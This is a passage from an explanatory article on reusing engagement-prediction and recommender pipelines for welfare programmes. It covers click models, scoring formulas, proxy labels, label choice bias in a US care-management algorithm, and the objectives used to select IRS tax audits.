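# Using engagement-prediction systems for welfare goals: what carries over

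## How an engagement pipeline works and what changes when its goal changes

A recommender system is software that selects which items to show a person, such as videos, posts, products or job adverts. A click predictor estimates how likely a person is to click on a particular item, usually an advert. Companies developed both to raise engagement, meaning recorded use of a service (clicks, minutes watched, calls listened to). Since about 2013, public agencies and charities have used the same methods to suggest vacancies to unemployed people, choose which mothers get a call from a health worker, aim adverts for food assistance and pick patients for extra care. Each of these programmes has a welfare goal, the improvement in people's lives that it is meant to bring about.

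When an engagement-prediction system is reused for a welfare goal, much of its pipeline may stay the same. The pipeline includes the logged data, the quantity a model predicts, the ranking it produces, and the test used to decide whether to launch. Engineers designed each part for a shop, a search engine or a social network, and some parts rely on assumptions that fit those settings better than they fit a jobcentre or a clinic.

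### From a log to a ranked list

Engagement pipelines differ little from company to company. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that they follow "a well-known template". To illustrate, suppose a job site shows each visitor ten vacancies and earns money when visitors click on them.

Each time a page loads, the site logs who the visitor was, which ten vacancies appeared, in what order, and which ones the visitor clicked. One row might show that a former warehouse worker, using a phone on a Tuesday evening, saw a night-shift driving job in third place and didn't click it.

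The engineers then choose a label, the recorded quantity that their model will predict. The obvious choice is the click data already in the log, with 1 for a click and 0 for no click. They could choose a submitted application or a hire instead, but those are rarer and arrive later. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026), which draws on the records of the French public employment service, covers more than 1.1 million search sessions but only 75,744 hires, or roughly one recorded hire for every fifteen sessions. The service's records can also miss hires that happen elsewhere.

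The next part is the model, a formula with adjustable numbers. A computer tunes those numbers until the formula's output, a probability between 0 and 1, matches the clicks recorded in the log. If the model gives 0.04 to a large batch of showings, visitors should have clicked on about four in every hundred of them. *On the Factory Floor* (2022) describes Google's advert model, which predicts the probability of a click for each pair of an advert and a search query. It has billions of adjustable numbers and trains on more than a hundred billion examples, each still labelled only as a click or no click.

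These probabilities are usually small. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Such systems are accurate in the aggregate but poor at predicting what any one person will do. A wrong prediction hardly matters on a feed, where the user can scroll past the post, but it matters more when predictions are used to decide who gets a nurse's time.

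The system uses its predictions to give each item a score, then ranks the items by score. On the job site, the score can simply be the click probability, and the page shows the ten vacancies with the highest scores. Large platforms add stages before and after this step. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the published code of X, formerly Twitter. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts and scores each with models that predict how the user will engage with it. Filters before and after scoring remove posts that are too old, unsafe or already familiar to the user, and a final stage mixes in adverts.

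Before releasing a new version to everyone, the company runs a randomised test, or A/B test, in which half the visitors are randomly assigned to the old version and half to the new one. If visitors using the new version click more over a fortnight, it replaces the old one. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes this test as the last step of a routine: designers spot an opportunity, try the idea on existing data, perhaps show it to a few users, and then test it online against measures such as clicks, engagement time or purchases.

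Finally, the engineers retrain the model on the new log, which holds clicks only on items the previous version selected. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's decisions shape its next training data. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) lists several distortions in such data, two of which are easy to see on the job site. Exposure bias arises because a missing click may only mean that the person never saw the item. Position bias arises because items near the top get attention whatever their merit, so the driving job's low click count is weak evidence about the job if it sat in tenth place all month.

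### The two scoring formulas

Adverts need a price as well as a probability. In a pay-per-click auction the advertiser pays only if someone clicks, so the auctioneer ranks adverts by what one showing is worth on average:

expected value = bid × probability of a click

Suppose employer A bids €2.00 per click and its ad has a 1% chance of being clicked. The expected value is 2.00 × 0.01 = €0.020. Employer B bids only €0.50, but its ad has a 5% chance, so its expected value is €0.025 and B wins. *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions* (2024) describes the standard auction rule, under which the winner pays only if the ad is clicked. The price is the runner-up's expected value divided by the winner's click probability, which here is 0.020 / 0.05 = €0.40. Click probability helps determine which ad appears and what the advertiser pays, so advertising companies put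 a lot of work into predicting it.

A social feed has no bids for ordinary posts, and a user can do several things with each one. The usual score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action and each w is the weight that the platform gives to that action. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report the weights that X published in 2023, among them 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet (passing the post on to one's own followers) and 0.5 for a like. Take two posts and ignore the other actions. Post A has a 2% chance of a reply, 5% of a retweet and 30% of a like:

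13.5 × 0.02 + 1.0 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.47

Post B has chances of 4%, 1% and 10%, which gives 0.54 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.60. B goes first, although A is three times as likely to get a like.

Li and Gao distinguish the formula's probabilities, which are forecasts that can be checked against what users later did, from its weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each action is worth. Data can't show that a reply is worth 27 likes. In August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0 in place of 13.5. If the other two weights had stayed the same, A would now score 0.30 and B 0.26, reversing their order. The effect across a whole feed may be slight, though. When Li and Gao simulated X's ranking with the new weights, the order of posts barely changed (its rank correlation with the old order was 0.995).

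### How the methods reached social programmes

People carried these methods from one field to another, and some explained at the time what they were doing. Rayid Ghani studied consumer behaviour in large datasets at Accenture, a consulting firm, before becoming chief scientist of Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign. His team there built tools for fundraising, voter turnout and advertising. According to the University of Chicago's *Rayid Ghani, Obama campaign chief data scientist, joins UChicago*, he then hoped to adapt those methods to education, public safety and health care.

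The first project was a summer fellowship for 36 trainee data scientists to work with governments and non-profits. Newswise's *Eric Schmidt & Obama Chief Data Scientist Bring Data Fellowship to Chicago* (2013) reported that the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, funded it. In Data Science for Social Good's founding statement, *The data deluge*, the organisers complained of too few data scientists and "too many spending their days optimizing ads instead of bettering lives". They objected to what the data scientists worked on, not to their methods. They also conceded that governments and charities often lacked enough data, or the right kind.

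A Google team worked with ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, on a model that chooses which mothers get a call from a health worker. Taneja and Tambe (2022) write in *Using ML to Boost Engagement with a Maternal and Child Health Program* that the quantity to maximise is "engagement with the program".

Public employment services already held databases of vacancies and jobseekers. The OECD's *A new dawn for public employment services* reports that half of the services in OECD countries were using AI by 2024, most commonly to match jobseekers with vacancies. Several had used AI for a decade. In Europe, 63% of services report using it to profile jobseekers, according to The Brussels Times' *Rise in digital tools reshapes jobseeker services as EU labour markets evolve* (2026). Neither figure distinguishes between tools that learn from clicks and tools that compare the skills on a CV with those in an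 advert, so both are better read as upper limits on the use of engagement methods.

### What a team replaces and what it keeps

Suppose a public employment service takes over the invented job site's software. The table covers each part of the pipeline, and its last column lists what carries over unless someone decides to change it.

| Part | On the commercial site | What the new team replaces on purpose | What stays by default |
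|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Revenue from clicks | The stated goal: people in suitable work | The designers' own idea of success |
| Log | Vacancies shown, clicks | Privacy rules, links to agency records | Logged behaviour as evidence of what people need |
| Label | Click | Sometimes an application or a hire | The label nearest to hand |
| Model | Probability of a click | Inputs such as qualifications and travel time | A forecast of what people will do, with no estimate of what the service changes |
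| Ranking score | Bid × probability, or a weighted sum | Bids disappear, weights change | Ranking by likelihood |
| Launch test | Clicks per visitor | Ethical review, new headline measures | A short test on early behaviour |
| Retraining | On the latest log | The timetable | Training on the system's own output |

The defaults persist mostly because their data is easy to collect. A click log exists on the first day, while a record of who was still in work a year later takes a year and a data-sharing agreement. Companies met the same difficulty with their own larger aims. Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that they have no good way to connect the choice of one post for one user to long-term results, whereas engagement gives feedback on every post.

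In 2018 Facebook gave its existing ranking system a new goal, which was to show users less from media and brands and more from friends and family. Its engineers wrote a new score called "meaningful social interactions", which was still a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments and similar actions, adjusted for how close the user was to the poster. By 2019, according to Narayanan, the company had realised that posts which stoked outrage and division were gaining reach, the reverse of what it wanted. Narayanan pieced the formula together from company statements and leaked documents. Without a comparison group, this account can't show how much of the change the new score caused.

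Changing the weights is the easiest way to give a pipeline a new goal, but it may be a weak one. Li and Gao simulated X's ranking on posts about the 2024 US election, aiming to reduce the exposure of links to low-credibility websites relative to credible ones. They tried 2,083 sets of weights, and 74.3% of them made the gap in exposure worse. They also changed the form of the score, so that a post's likes counted in full only if it had enough predicted replies and quotes. No set of weights achieved 80% of the improvement from that change. This was a simulation, and its goal concerned information rather than health or income, but an agency that changes only the weights in a weighted sum faces much the same limitation.

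Ekstrand and colleagues worry about the top row of the table. They write that when designers extend their usual process to social good, the resulting system reflects the social objectives the designers had in mind, and the designers also judge whether it has met them. They propose including users and other people the system affects as co-designers. They argue for this from principle and case studies, so it remains unclear how much it would improve outcomes.

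### Proxies, Goodhart's law and a rival explanation

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of one that matters more but is harder to measure. Engagement was always a proxy, since companies wanted revenue and returning customers. In a welfare programme, it has to stand in for an outcome less directly connected to it. In *Decisions and Deployment*, Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) call listening to the messages in the Indian health calls "a strong proxy" and health behaviour "the ultimate metric".

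A proxy can be misleading from the start. Jobseekers, for example, may click on a famous employer out of curiosity, with no prospect of a job there. A proxy can also start out accurate and get worse. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once somebody makes it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart put forward the idea in 1975 when writing about British monetary policy. Until 2012, YouTube optimised for the rate at which viewers clicked on videos, and lurid thumbnails spread across the site as video makers competed for reach. Clicks had been fair evidence that viewers wanted a video, but they came to reflect the appeal of its thumbnail instead. The company then switched to optimising for expected watch time.

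Goodhart was writing about central banks, however, so any problems with using engagement methods in welfare work may come from relying on imperfect measures in general, rather than from engagement systems in particular. Health organisations, for example, have used predicted medical cost to choose patients for extra care, without any feed or advert being involved. If imperfect measures are the cause, a jobcentre will gain little by replacing clicks with its own administrative records, and reformers are mistaken to blame the habits of the advertising industry.

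The two explanations predict different things. If the inheritance matters, changing the ranking rule, or showing some vacancies at random to break the feedback loop, should shrink the fault even when the rest of the pipeline stays the same. If the rival explanation is right, the fault should be about as large in agencies that never logged a click. The answer may differ between rows of the table. Trouble with labels looks general, because any agency has to record something and will record what is easy. Frequent retraining on the system's own output looks more like an inherited problem, though caseworkers with paper files also tend to learn the outcomes only of people they chose to help.

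## Choosing what the model predicts

Databases don't directly record whether people are better off, so a team with a welfare goal trains its model to predict something that is already recorded, such as spending, diagnoses or job applications. The team then judges the model by how well it predicts that measure.

The main danger at this stage is label choice bias, a systematic error that affects some groups because the label relates to the real goal differently for them. Ordinary accuracy tests miss it because they compare predictions with the label, and a model can predict a bad label very well for every group.

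### A procedure for choosing a label

A team can look for the fault in four steps, three of them before it trains anything.

1. Write down the quantity the programme cares about, ignoring for the moment what the database holds. For a public employment service, this might be months in suitable work over the next two years.
2. List the recorded quantities that could stand for it. The service might have clicks on vacancies, applications sent through its site, hires that employers report, and payroll tax records.
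3. For each one, ask whom the record undercounts and why. Clicks miss people who ask at the counter or search on a friend's account. Payroll records miss the self-employed and anyone who works across a border. Some labels also depend on the agency's own earlier decisions, as when inspectors can find fraud only where they look.
4. Once there is a score, compare groups at equal scores on a measure of the goal that played no part in the label.

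The last step is the equal-score check. Write R for the score and H for the independent measure. The score passes if, at every value r,

average H among people in group A with R = r is the same as average H among people in group B with R = r

If the averages differ, the same score means different things for the two groups, and a single cut-off sets different standards for them. Measuring H in a survey of a few hundred people may be enough to reveal a large gap, and it costs far less than building a new label for the whole population.

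### A worked example

Suppose a clinic can offer extra nursing and ranks people by their predicted medical spending next year. It serves two groups of 100 people, each with ten people at every level of need from 1 to 10. Hospitals and doctors spend $1,000 a year per unit of need on the first group and only $700 on the second, perhaps because the second lives further from a hospital. The model predicts everyone's spending exactly, and the clinic offers extra nursing to anyone whose predicted spending is $5,000 or more.

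need at the cut-off = cut-off ÷ spending per unit of need

People in the first group qualify at 5,000 / 1,000 = 5 units of need, and people in the second at 5,000 / 700, or about 7.1. Sixty people qualify in the first group (levels 5 to 10) and thirty in the second (levels 8 to 10). A person in the second group with 7 units of need has predicted spending of $4,900 and doesn't get a nurse, while someone in the first group with 5 units does.

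Every prediction is right to the dollar, so an accuracy test would not reveal the fault. The equal-score check does reveal it, because at a score of $7,000, people in the first group have 7 units of need and people in the second have 10.

If the clinic ranked by need instead and kept its 90 places, it would serve everyone at level 7 or above and half of the people at level 6. The two groups would get about 45 places each. Alternatively, it could keep the spending label and lower the second group's cut-off to $3,500. But to set that cut-off, it has to know that spending on the second group is $700 per unit, which it can learn only by measuring need. If it has to measure need anyway, it might as well train the model on need.

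### The care-management algorithm

The best-documented real case has the same structure. Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide whom to enrol. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, October 2019) cites industry estimates that tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the US each year. Outsiders can rarely inspect these tools, but the researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used one, and they could see its inputs, scores and label.

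The tool used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict their total medical spending in the following year. If a patient's score was above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically identified them for the programme. If it was above the 55th, the hospital prompted their doctor to consider enrolling them.

The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients between 2013 and 2015. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared the groups on spending, the score looked fair. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

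At the 97th percentile of the tool's scores, however, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The tool predicted costs accurately but understated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients, because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Insurance can't explain the difference in this sample. The researchers suggest that transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients contribute to it, but they can't say how much each does.

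To estimate how many places were affected, they then ran a simulation that swapped the White patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black patients made up only about 12% of the sample, so a simple headcount would have suggested that the tool already favoured them. But a headcount doesn't account for their being sicker on average.

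To isolate the effect of the label, the team trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table shows what share of each outcome occurred among the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
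| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions that flare up | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer comparing them on accuracy might have chosen any of them. The Black share of the selected group nearly doubles between the first row and the last, but it still falls well short of the simulation's 46.5%. The simulation swapped patients according to the conditions they turned out to have, while a real model has to forecast illness from last year's claims, so the lower figure is a better guide to what relabelling alone can achieve.

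Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random within each band of the score would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%.

### What happened after the finding

The researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then replaced the spending label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted spending, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

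The 2019 paper ends with a plan to put better health measures into a future version of the product. The 84% therefore comes from the developer's records and doesn't show that any patient got a nurse as a result. To protect patients' privacy, Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic dataset, which two groups reanalysed in 2024. One group studied which inputs a model should have, and the other studied what an equal-score check can prove. Neither evaluated the developer's later product.

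In December 2023, *JAMA Network Open* published guiding principles on racial and ethnic disparities from health care algorithms. The Medical Xpress announcement, *Guiding principles to address bias in health care algorithms* (2023), assigns responsibility for preventing bias to developers, users, the health care industry and regulators. A more recent technical proposal, *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), starts from the observation that models trained on proxy labels can inherit and amplify bias, and tries to correct this by changing the model's inputs.

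### When spending is a reasonable label

The developer had sensible reasons for predicting spending. Almost every treatment is billed, so spending records cover nearly all the care that people receive. The insurer already has the data, in one unit, at no extra cost. Health has no single measure, and anyone who builds one must decide how many points of blood pressure equal a case of arthritis. The programme was also partly meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable and note that it was standard. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms, it measured how well they predicted cost.

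The defence holds fully where the goal is to predict spending. An insurer deciding how much money to set aside for next year wants to know what patients will cost, and correcting for unequal access would make its forecast worse. The defence also holds where spending per unit of need is about the same for everyone in the ranking. If the invented clinic's second group received $980 per unit instead of $700, its members would qualify at 5.1 units, compared with 5 for the first group, and few people would think a new label worth the trouble. A team can use the equal-score check to find out whether it is in that position.

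For the care programme, the budget argument is weaker than it looks. Such programmes don't reduce total costs, according to the evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues review. They mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and they raise spending on primary care and help at home. So even a manager interested only in savings should want to find avoidable spending. The table shows that a model trained on avoidable spending finds more of it than one trained on total spending, and selects a larger share of Black patients. A manager who switched to predicting chronic conditions would select patients who account for only 12.1% of all spending, down from 16.5%.

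Health labels have faults too. A chronic condition enters the record only when a doctor diagnoses it, and a label built on diagnoses gives hospitals a reason to record more of them.

### How much an equal-score check can prove

The check also depends on diagnosis, so the independent measure may undercount the same people as the label. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) defines a label as biased if groups with the same predicted value have different average outcomes on the real goal, even when the label is predicted as well as possible for each group separately. Bias in this sense comes from the label, so improving the model cannot remove it.

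Suppose the second measure is a consequence of the goal and depends on group membership only through the goal, as a blood sugar reading depends on diabetes. If groups with equal scores differ on this measure, they must also differ on the goal. Finding no difference proves less, because a noisy measure can hide a real one. And if the measure undercounts one group, groups with equal scores can look the same on it while differing on the goal.

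In the hospital data, Black patients were sicker than White patients but had fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year against 4.94. Fewer visits mean fewer chances of a diagnosis, so the count of conditions probably missed more of Black patients' illness. The true gap may therefore have been wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8, which would strengthen the original finding. If the count had missed more of White patients' illness instead, it could have shown a gap where none existed. This is a good reason to use several measures, as the hospital study did.

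### Why extra inputs can make things worse

People who build click predictors learn to give the model every input they can find, because useful inputs raise accuracy and training usually gives the others little weight. This habit is sound when the label is the goal, as it is for an advertiser who pays per click and wants to predict clicks accurately.

If the invented clinic's model knows each person's units of need but not their group, its best prediction for everyone is the average, $850 per unit. Both groups then reach predicted spending of $5,000 at about 5.9 units, so people with equal needs are treated equally. Adding each person's group or postcode as an input makes the spending predictions perfect but worsens the choice of patients, because the unequal cut-offs of 5 and 7.1 units return.

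Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved when this happens. They compare a simple model with a fuller one that has an extra input, both trained on the proxy, and measure each model's mean squared error on the true goal. The difference comes to

(fuller model's error on the goal) − (simple model's error on the goal) = G − 2C

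G is the amount by which the extra input reduces error on the proxy, and it is never negative. C is the average covariance between the fuller model's prediction and the true goal, among people who are alike on the original inputs. It measures whether the extra input moves predictions in the right direction. The fuller model does worse on the goal whenever C is less than half of G. So the more the extra input improves predictions of the proxy, the larger C must be for the fuller model to do no worse on the goal.

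There is a simpler test for a single extra input that enters the model linearly. The model is better without the input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it goes up with the proxy and down with the goal, or the reverse. The same is true if the input has no relation to the goal, like the group label in the clinic.

Their leading example is a risk score for judges, trained on arrests because nobody records every offence. Take two people with four arrests each last year. Police in the first person's district make an arrest for one offence in five, and police in the second's for one in ten, so the first committed about 20 offences and the second about 40. Suppose people's behaviour tends to drift halfway back towards an average of 10 offences a year. Next year the first person will commit 15 and the second 25. Expected arrests are 15 × 1/5 = 3 for the first and 25 × 1/10 = 2.5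 for the second. A model that knows the district ranks the first person as the higher risk. It is right about arrests and wrong about crime. (The figures are invented, but the reasoning is theirs: where policing is heavy, it takes fewer offences to build up the same record.)

The rule is hard to apply because it depends on how the input relates to the goal, which nobody has recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had this problem with real records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They had data on rearrests but not on offences, so they simulated offending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out location helped if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and hurt if they were sufficiently more likely to. Judging which is more plausible requires knowledge of local policing.

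The health data allowed a firmer test because it includes later illness. The researchers trained two models on the synthetic dataset to predict spending. One had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every programme size they tried, and it also selected more Black patients. Past spending predicts future spending very well, but among people with the same diagnoses it partly reflects how easily they can get to a doctor.

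Dropping inputs can help when a team has only a poor label. If the label differs from the goal only by random noise, the usual advice to add more inputs still holds. If a better label is available for some of the population, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest using that subset to test which inputs help, even if it is too small to train on.

Other work supports the idea that the damage depends on the inputs as well as the label. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) added label bias to several standard datasets and measured how unfairly the resulting models treated different groups. Unfairness grew faster where other inputs revealed a person's group. In two datasets where they revealed little, even the maximum amount of label bias made no significant difference. The 2026 paper on rubric embeddings builds the inputs from criteria that experts have linked to the real outcome.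 In each case, somebody has to justify an input by its relation to the goal, a step that engineers can skip when they predict clicks.

### Tax audits: which error to look for

The choice of label matters as much in tax audits as it did in the hospital's tool. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses models to choose which tax returns to audit. It also runs the country's largest cash-based safety net programme, the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which pays about $64 billion a year to some 31 million low- and middle-income working households. An audit usually freezes the household's refund, and it can discourage people from claiming money they are entitled to.

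A model can estimate the probability that a tax return is wrong or the amount of tax the person has failed to report. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, compared the two using about 72,000 audits of randomly chosen returns from 2010 to 2014, which reveal errors even among people the IRS would not normally audit. They trained random forests (models that average many decision trees) to make each estimate, then used each model to select the top 0.644% of taxpayers, about 1.1 million audits a year.

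Only 3.5% of the audits selected by the model that predicted whether a return understated tax by more than $200 fell on people who had made no such error. But it selected almost entirely people with lower-middle and middle incomes, left out the richest fifth, and would have brought in $3.05 billion. The model that predicted the amount of understated tax shifted audits towards high earners and would have brought in $10.22 billion, but 23.3% of the people it selected had no substantial error. At 1.1 million audits a year, that is roughly 260,000 people instead of about 40,000, so an agency that worries about harassing compliant taxpayers could reasonably hesitate to use the second model.

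The same study also tried a more familiar fix, which kept the yes-or-no label but forced the model to catch misreporters at equal rates in every income group. Revenue fell to $0.69 billion, and the model still selected too few of the highest earners. Changing the label shifted audits toward higher earners and also raised revenue, while the fairness constraint couldn't do both.

The racial gap has a different explanation. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated each filer's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. They then calculated the gap with one method that tends to understate it and another that tends to overstate it, and confirmed the direction of both errors using North Carolina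 voter records, which list race. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

In the team's preferred breakdown, only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, whose claimants the IRS audits heavily. Most of the gap is between Black and other EITC claimants. Black claimants were audited at higher rates than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. This comparison reverses the equal-score check by holding the goal fixed and comparing who gets selected.

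To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues simulated different objectives on the random audits, keeping the share of claimants audited at its real level of 1.45%. The rows marked "predicted" use a model, while those marked "actual" are benchmarks that assume perfect knowledge of each return.

| What the selection rule looks for | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreported tax per audit |
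|---|---|---|---|
| IRS practice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | |
| Total underreported tax, actual | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Overclaimed credits, actual | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

In the simulations, selecting audits to find overclaimed credits reproduces most of the racial gap, while selecting them to find all underreported tax reverses it. According to IRS documents, the main programme for selecting EITC audits looks for people who don't qualify for these credits, so the third and fourth simulated rules are close to what the agency was doing.

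The two objectives lead auditors to different mistakes. Overclaimed credits mostly come from claiming a child who doesn't qualify, often because of rules about residence and family relationships. Audits found this error for an estimated 26.6% of Black claimants and 16.3% of others. One likely reason is that marriage rates are lower among Black Americans, and the rules don't let people claim an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child. The largest amounts of missing tax come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. A search for overclaimed credits gives them low priority because the credit is capped, however much income they hide.

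Elzayn and colleagues tested whether predicting how much a taxpayer misreported, instead of whether they misreported, would close the racial gap in audits, and found no consistent effect. Switching to a yes-or-no label raised the Black audit rate relative to others when the objective was total underreporting, but lowered it when the objective was overclaimed credits. Taken together, the two tax studies show that the choice between "whether" and "how much" strongly affects who is audited by income, while the choice of which error to count affects who is audited by race. A team that fixed only one of these problems could miss the other.

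Even if the IRS has good reasons to pursue credits, that doesn't explain the whole racial gap in audit rates. If the IRS had perfect knowledge of overclaims, the gap would be 1.08 percentage points instead of 1.96. Missing input data may contribute to the difference. The IRS uses birth certificates to check whether a claimant is related to a child, and the father's details are missing for 53.6% of returns from Black claimants with children and 36.9% of others. When the researchers retrained their credit model without six inputs that were both influential and unevenly distributed by race, it found a similar amount of overclaiming at the actual audit rate, with a much smaller racial gap. The IRS's model is confidential and may behave differently, but the result fits the case against including every available input.

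The objective that widens the gap also costs less to pursue. Most credit audits consist of a letter asking for documents, and auditing an EITC return costs the IRS about $23 in staff time, or about $370 if the return has substantial business income. If the agency switched its objective to total underreporting and did the same number of EITC audits, the share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and examination costs would rise almost tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would still need more trained examiners, and in the short term it would probably have to do fewer audits.

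Whether auditing the rich or the poor brings in more for its cost depends on how the agency counts costs. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. But when Black and colleagues simulated a rule that picked audits purely by revenue relative to cost, the audits fell almost entirely on people with lower incomes. One possible reason is that the first study estimates the yield for whole income groups, while the simulated rule could pick out individual tax returns where a cheap letter was likely to recover some money. An agency could therefore choose a good measure of missing tax, divide it by the cost of each audit to make the best use of its budget, and again concentrate its audits on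 the lower-income people it had meant to stop singling out.

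## Ranking items by predicted behaviour: when clicks and applications stand in for benefit

Facebook announced a ranking score called "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave users' well-being as the reason. He wrote that connecting with friends and family online could do people good, that passively reading articles or watching videos might not do as much, and that he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. The score was still a weighted sum of predicted actions. In the formula that leaked in 2021, a like earned one point, a reshare or an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment thirty.

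An angry reaction therefore counted as much as five likes. People write long comments to friends they care about and also to people who infuriate them, and a predicted comment doesn't distinguish between the two. The company noticed that outrage was gaining reach and cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in 2020. That dealt with one misleading action, but the company still had to infer from users' behaviour whether a post did them any good.

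### Working back from behaviour to what people want

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, use the term "inversion problem" for cases where the goal depends on a mental state, such as what a person wants or knows, but the data record only what the person did. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and the crew can turn that time into a distance because physics describes how sound travels through water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Inferring what people want from their clicks requires a similar account of how wants produce clicks. Few engagement systems include one, partly because a click seems to need no interpretation.

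Their main example is an invented "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner finds Doritos hard to resist, so they buy only small bags. Because the small bags always get eaten, the pantry orders large ones, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to. The pantry's predictions of what the owner eats are excellent, and another year of data would improve them, but that data would not reveal that the owner wanted to eat less.

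There is some evidence that this happens on real platforms. Kleinberg et al. describe an audit of two Facebook rankings, the feed of friends' posts and the suggestions of new friends. For White users in the US, the feed placed posts by Black friends systematically lower, and the reverse held for Black users. In India, it placed Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users. The pattern held after the auditors accounted for each user's interest in the content, and users said in a survey that they valued the two groups' posts about equally. The friend suggestions showed no such pattern. The proposed explanation is that people scroll through a feed almost automatically but think before they add a friend, so the feed's training data contain more of the bias that people would disown on reflection. Time pressure increased the bias in a laboratory version, which supports this explanation, though the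 two Facebook rankings also differ in other ways.

An agency doesn't avoid the problem just by training a model on professionals' judgments instead of the public's clicks and applications. Software that reads X-rays usually learns to predict what a radiologist said about past images. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, and a model trained on their reports learns from the tired readings as well as the fresh ones. An employment service that trained a model on caseworkers' past referrals would have the same problem.

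If the operator's goal is engagement, there is no need to infer from people's behaviour whether they benefit. The problem arises when someone uses the ranking for another purpose, such as improving welfare. Researchers have done the most to measure how much this matters in job recommendation.

### What an application reveals about a job

A jobseeker who applies for a vacancy shows that it seemed worth the trouble of applying, but not how far the expected benefit outweighed that trouble. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, the French study of job recommendations, derives a welfare score from this observation in a few steps.

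Suppose a jobseeker comes across a vacancy and thinks about applying. Let p be the probability that an application leads to a hire. Then

gain from applying = p × (value of the job − value of searching on) − (1 − p) × cost of rejection − cost of applying

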